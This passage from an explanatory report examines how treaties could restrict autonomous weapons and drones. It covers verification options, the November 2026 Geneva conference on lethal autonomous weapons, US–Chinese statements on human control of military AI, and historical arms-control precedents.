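A treaty could restrict drones without addressing their software. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments that fear swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whether or not anyone is steering them. Several Cold War treaties set a precedent by restricting whole classes of missiles, including those with conventional warheads, because nobody could easily verify a rule that covered only nuclear ones. But those conventional missiles mattered much less to the superpowers than small drones now matter to Ukraine and Russia. Anyone can also attach explosives to a civilian drone, so a ban would be easier to check on military bases than in workshops.

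Rules of behavior would let armed forces keep their drones. A rule could, for instance, require autonomous ships to signal clearly before using force, so that a patrol does not turn into a battle by accident. Other navies could see whether a ship obeyed, but what they saw would be a reliable guide only until its owner changed the software. They could never observe whether a government had given AI a role in commanding its nuclear weapons.

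Continuous monitoring would reveal software updates, but Lamberth and Scharre point out that it could also cause false alarms. If an army improved its software on the eve of a conflict for innocent reasons, its enemy might conclude that it was breaking the treaty and about to attack. Restrictions built into a chip would avoid this problem, but nobody could correct a mistake in them.

Governments could also test weapons before using them and share the results. Testing would help a careful government find its own errors, and sharing the results would let other governments object to a badly designed weapon. But the state being inspected would choose which version to present, and honest results would show a rival what the weapon fails to recognize.

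The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that states keep a record of each attack for later investigation. The operator's equipment would store the video, the commands and the time. The state would keep the record secret but immediately give an international body a hash of it, as a data center could do with its logs. If an attack later looked suspicious, investigators could ask for its record and check it against the hash.

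This method could work even when the drone is destroyed, because the control station keeps the record. It protects tactics better than live monitoring would. But a drone that attacks out of radio range can't report its final actions. A state could also leave its illegal attacks out of the system, so investigators would need other evidence that those attacks had happened. Investigators would arrive only after people had died, perhaps years later, and only if the accused government let them in. The method is best suited to a state that wants to show it is complying.

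### The conference in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons dates from 1980 and restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to finish a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

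Their review conference opened on 16 November 2026. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

Russia spent the first day objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union, and this pushed the discussion into informal meetings. Delegates spent the rest of the week on the wording. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, followed the changes closely in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Supporters of a binding protocol began with a plan to "negotiate" one by 2028. By Thursday evening every operative part was in square brackets,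 which mark text that states have not accepted.

A new draft on Friday used the term "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed to understand. Over the next few hours, the proposal changed to an ordinary protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. The draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about 2 a.m. on Saturday. Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by 3:30. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

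A group of government experts has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, Anews reported. The instrument could still become a binding protocol. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, expects the work to clarify which weapons international humanitarian law already allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

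| State or group | Position at the conference |
|---|---|
| Brazil and six co-sponsors | Negotiate a binding instrument |
| About 100 states | Binding rules soon |
| China and Iran | In favor of a new protocol, or open to one |
| France | A mix of binding and non-binding provisions |
| Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey | Reportedly preferred a non-binding agreement |
| United States | Reluctant to accept a binding treaty |
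| Israel | Against the proposed negotiations |
| Russia | Against negotiations of any kind |

The positions of American allies are less certain than the table suggests. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, lists European and NATO states as willing to accept a new protocol, but also names Britain, France, Germany and Turkey among the opponents of binding law. Perhaps these four would accept a protocol that mostly restated existing law. China's openness is also hard to interpret, because China risks little by supporting a proposal that Russia is certain to block.

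Accounts differ on the American role. Løvold writes that the United States and Russia weakened the text together and that both got what they wanted. Diplomats quoted by Antena 3 accused Russia of bad faith but said the Americans had looked for a compromise. Both accounts can be true, since the compromise left the United States with a veto over any binding rule. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* adds that the United States had wanted any negotiations to last five years, while the Red Cross and campaigners wanted one.

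Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and reminded governments that, in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiations. Løvold thinks supporters should now look for another forum. States banned cluster munitions this way in 2008, through a treaty negotiated outside the convention. They could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons the same way without waiting for Russia, but it would not bind Russia.

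The published wording of the mandate does not provide for verification, and the convention has no inspectorate. The experts could add inspections or records to the instrument, but only with the consent of governments that have just refused the word "negotiate".

### The American and Chinese accounts

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Geneva conference. On the morning of the September meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Xi said at the White House that AI should always be under human control.

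The two governments nevertheless agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, but the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry kept its own wording but said it respected the American one.

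The channel could help in a crisis. If an AI system attacked a power grid by mistake, for example, its government could say so before the other side retaliated. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. A government would also have to know about an incident and be willing to admit it. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the value of a hotline would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it.

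Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides should also use the dialogue to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would let each side learn how the other tests its models, but not verify that the tests are carried out.

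The claim about military decisions comes from an interview Bessent gave to CNBC on 20 November, the day after the meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that the presidents agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

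China's account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), relaying the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The reported statement does not mention armed forces, and it is presented as Xi's advice to both countries, not as something the two presidents agreed.

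| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | "Super Intelligence Dialogue"; next exchange by November | "AI Dialogue"; next exchange in November |
| Incidents, September | A bilateral communication channel | The same |
| Human control, November | Humans involved in any military decision; no autonomy in major military actions | AI in general should always remain under human control |
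| Source of the November account | Bessent's interview and Trump's remarks | Xinhua's summary of the meeting |

According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. By contrast, when Xi met Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, the White House published a sentence affirming that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was narrower and no easier to verify, but other governments could quote it.

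Bessent's two phrases differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone's choice to target a single truck, while "major military actions" probably would not. If only major actions count, a general could approve an offensive and let thousands of drones choose their own targets within it, and both governments could still say that a human had been involved.

Human involvement in a strike can also be minimal. Antena 3 reports that the United States, which used AI in its targeting, struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran. That is an average of one every minute and a half. Many officers may have reviewed different targets at once, and some may have spent hours on a single one. But a rule that only requires a human to approve each strike would be met even if an officer pressed a button without reviewing the target.

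Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to decide faster than its opponents. He expects commanders under pressure to rely on the machine's recommendation unless governments specify which decisions people must make. In the United States, Frudd reports, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The agreement as Bessent described it rules out so little that neither the command nor China's pursuit of speed would necessarily break it.

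*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The September texts provide for talks and messages, but not for inspections or exchange of data. The two countries can therefore discuss a suspected violation, but they have no agreed way to establish whether it occurred.

### Agreements that worked without inspections

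Some unverified commitments have changed what armies do. Lamberth and Scharre count the bans on anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers as successes. None requires formal inspections, although members of the mine and cluster-munition treaties must report on the destruction of their stocks. Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The ban on blinding lasers prohibits weapons designed to blind people permanently, rather than lasers above a certain power, so it depends on what the designer intended, much as a rule on autonomous weapons might depend on how a commander intended to use them.

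Informal restraint has worked too. Governments limit exports of certain missiles through the Missile Technology Control Regime, which is not legally binding. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs, though no formal agreement required it.

Fear of retaliation usually mattered more than legal form, as it had with the bombing of cities. The political scientist James Morrow, whose work Lamberth and Scharre cite, studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. He found that when one side broke a rule, the other almost always did the same. Britain, France and the Soviet Union allowed for such retaliation by declaring that the 1925 ban on poison gas would no longer bind them once someone else had used gas.

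Retaliation can enforce a rule only if people notice when someone breaks it. Soldiers know when they have been gassed, and a mine leaves fragments and wounded civilians. The victim of a drone strike usually cannot tell whether a pilot or software chose the target. An army might wrongly suspect its enemy of using autonomous weapons and abandon its own restraint, or it might keep obeying the rule without knowing that its enemy is breaking it.

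Military value is a further obstacle. At the start of the First World War, Germany tried to follow the rule that a submarine must surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it. Surfacing exposed the submarines to fire from ships with even light guns, and Germany abandoned the rule. An army that kept a pilot in control of every drone would face a similar choice whenever the enemy jammed its radio links.

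Even the mine ban has weakened where governments feel threatened. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the treaty, and Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations. All six thought they might need mines against the Russian army.
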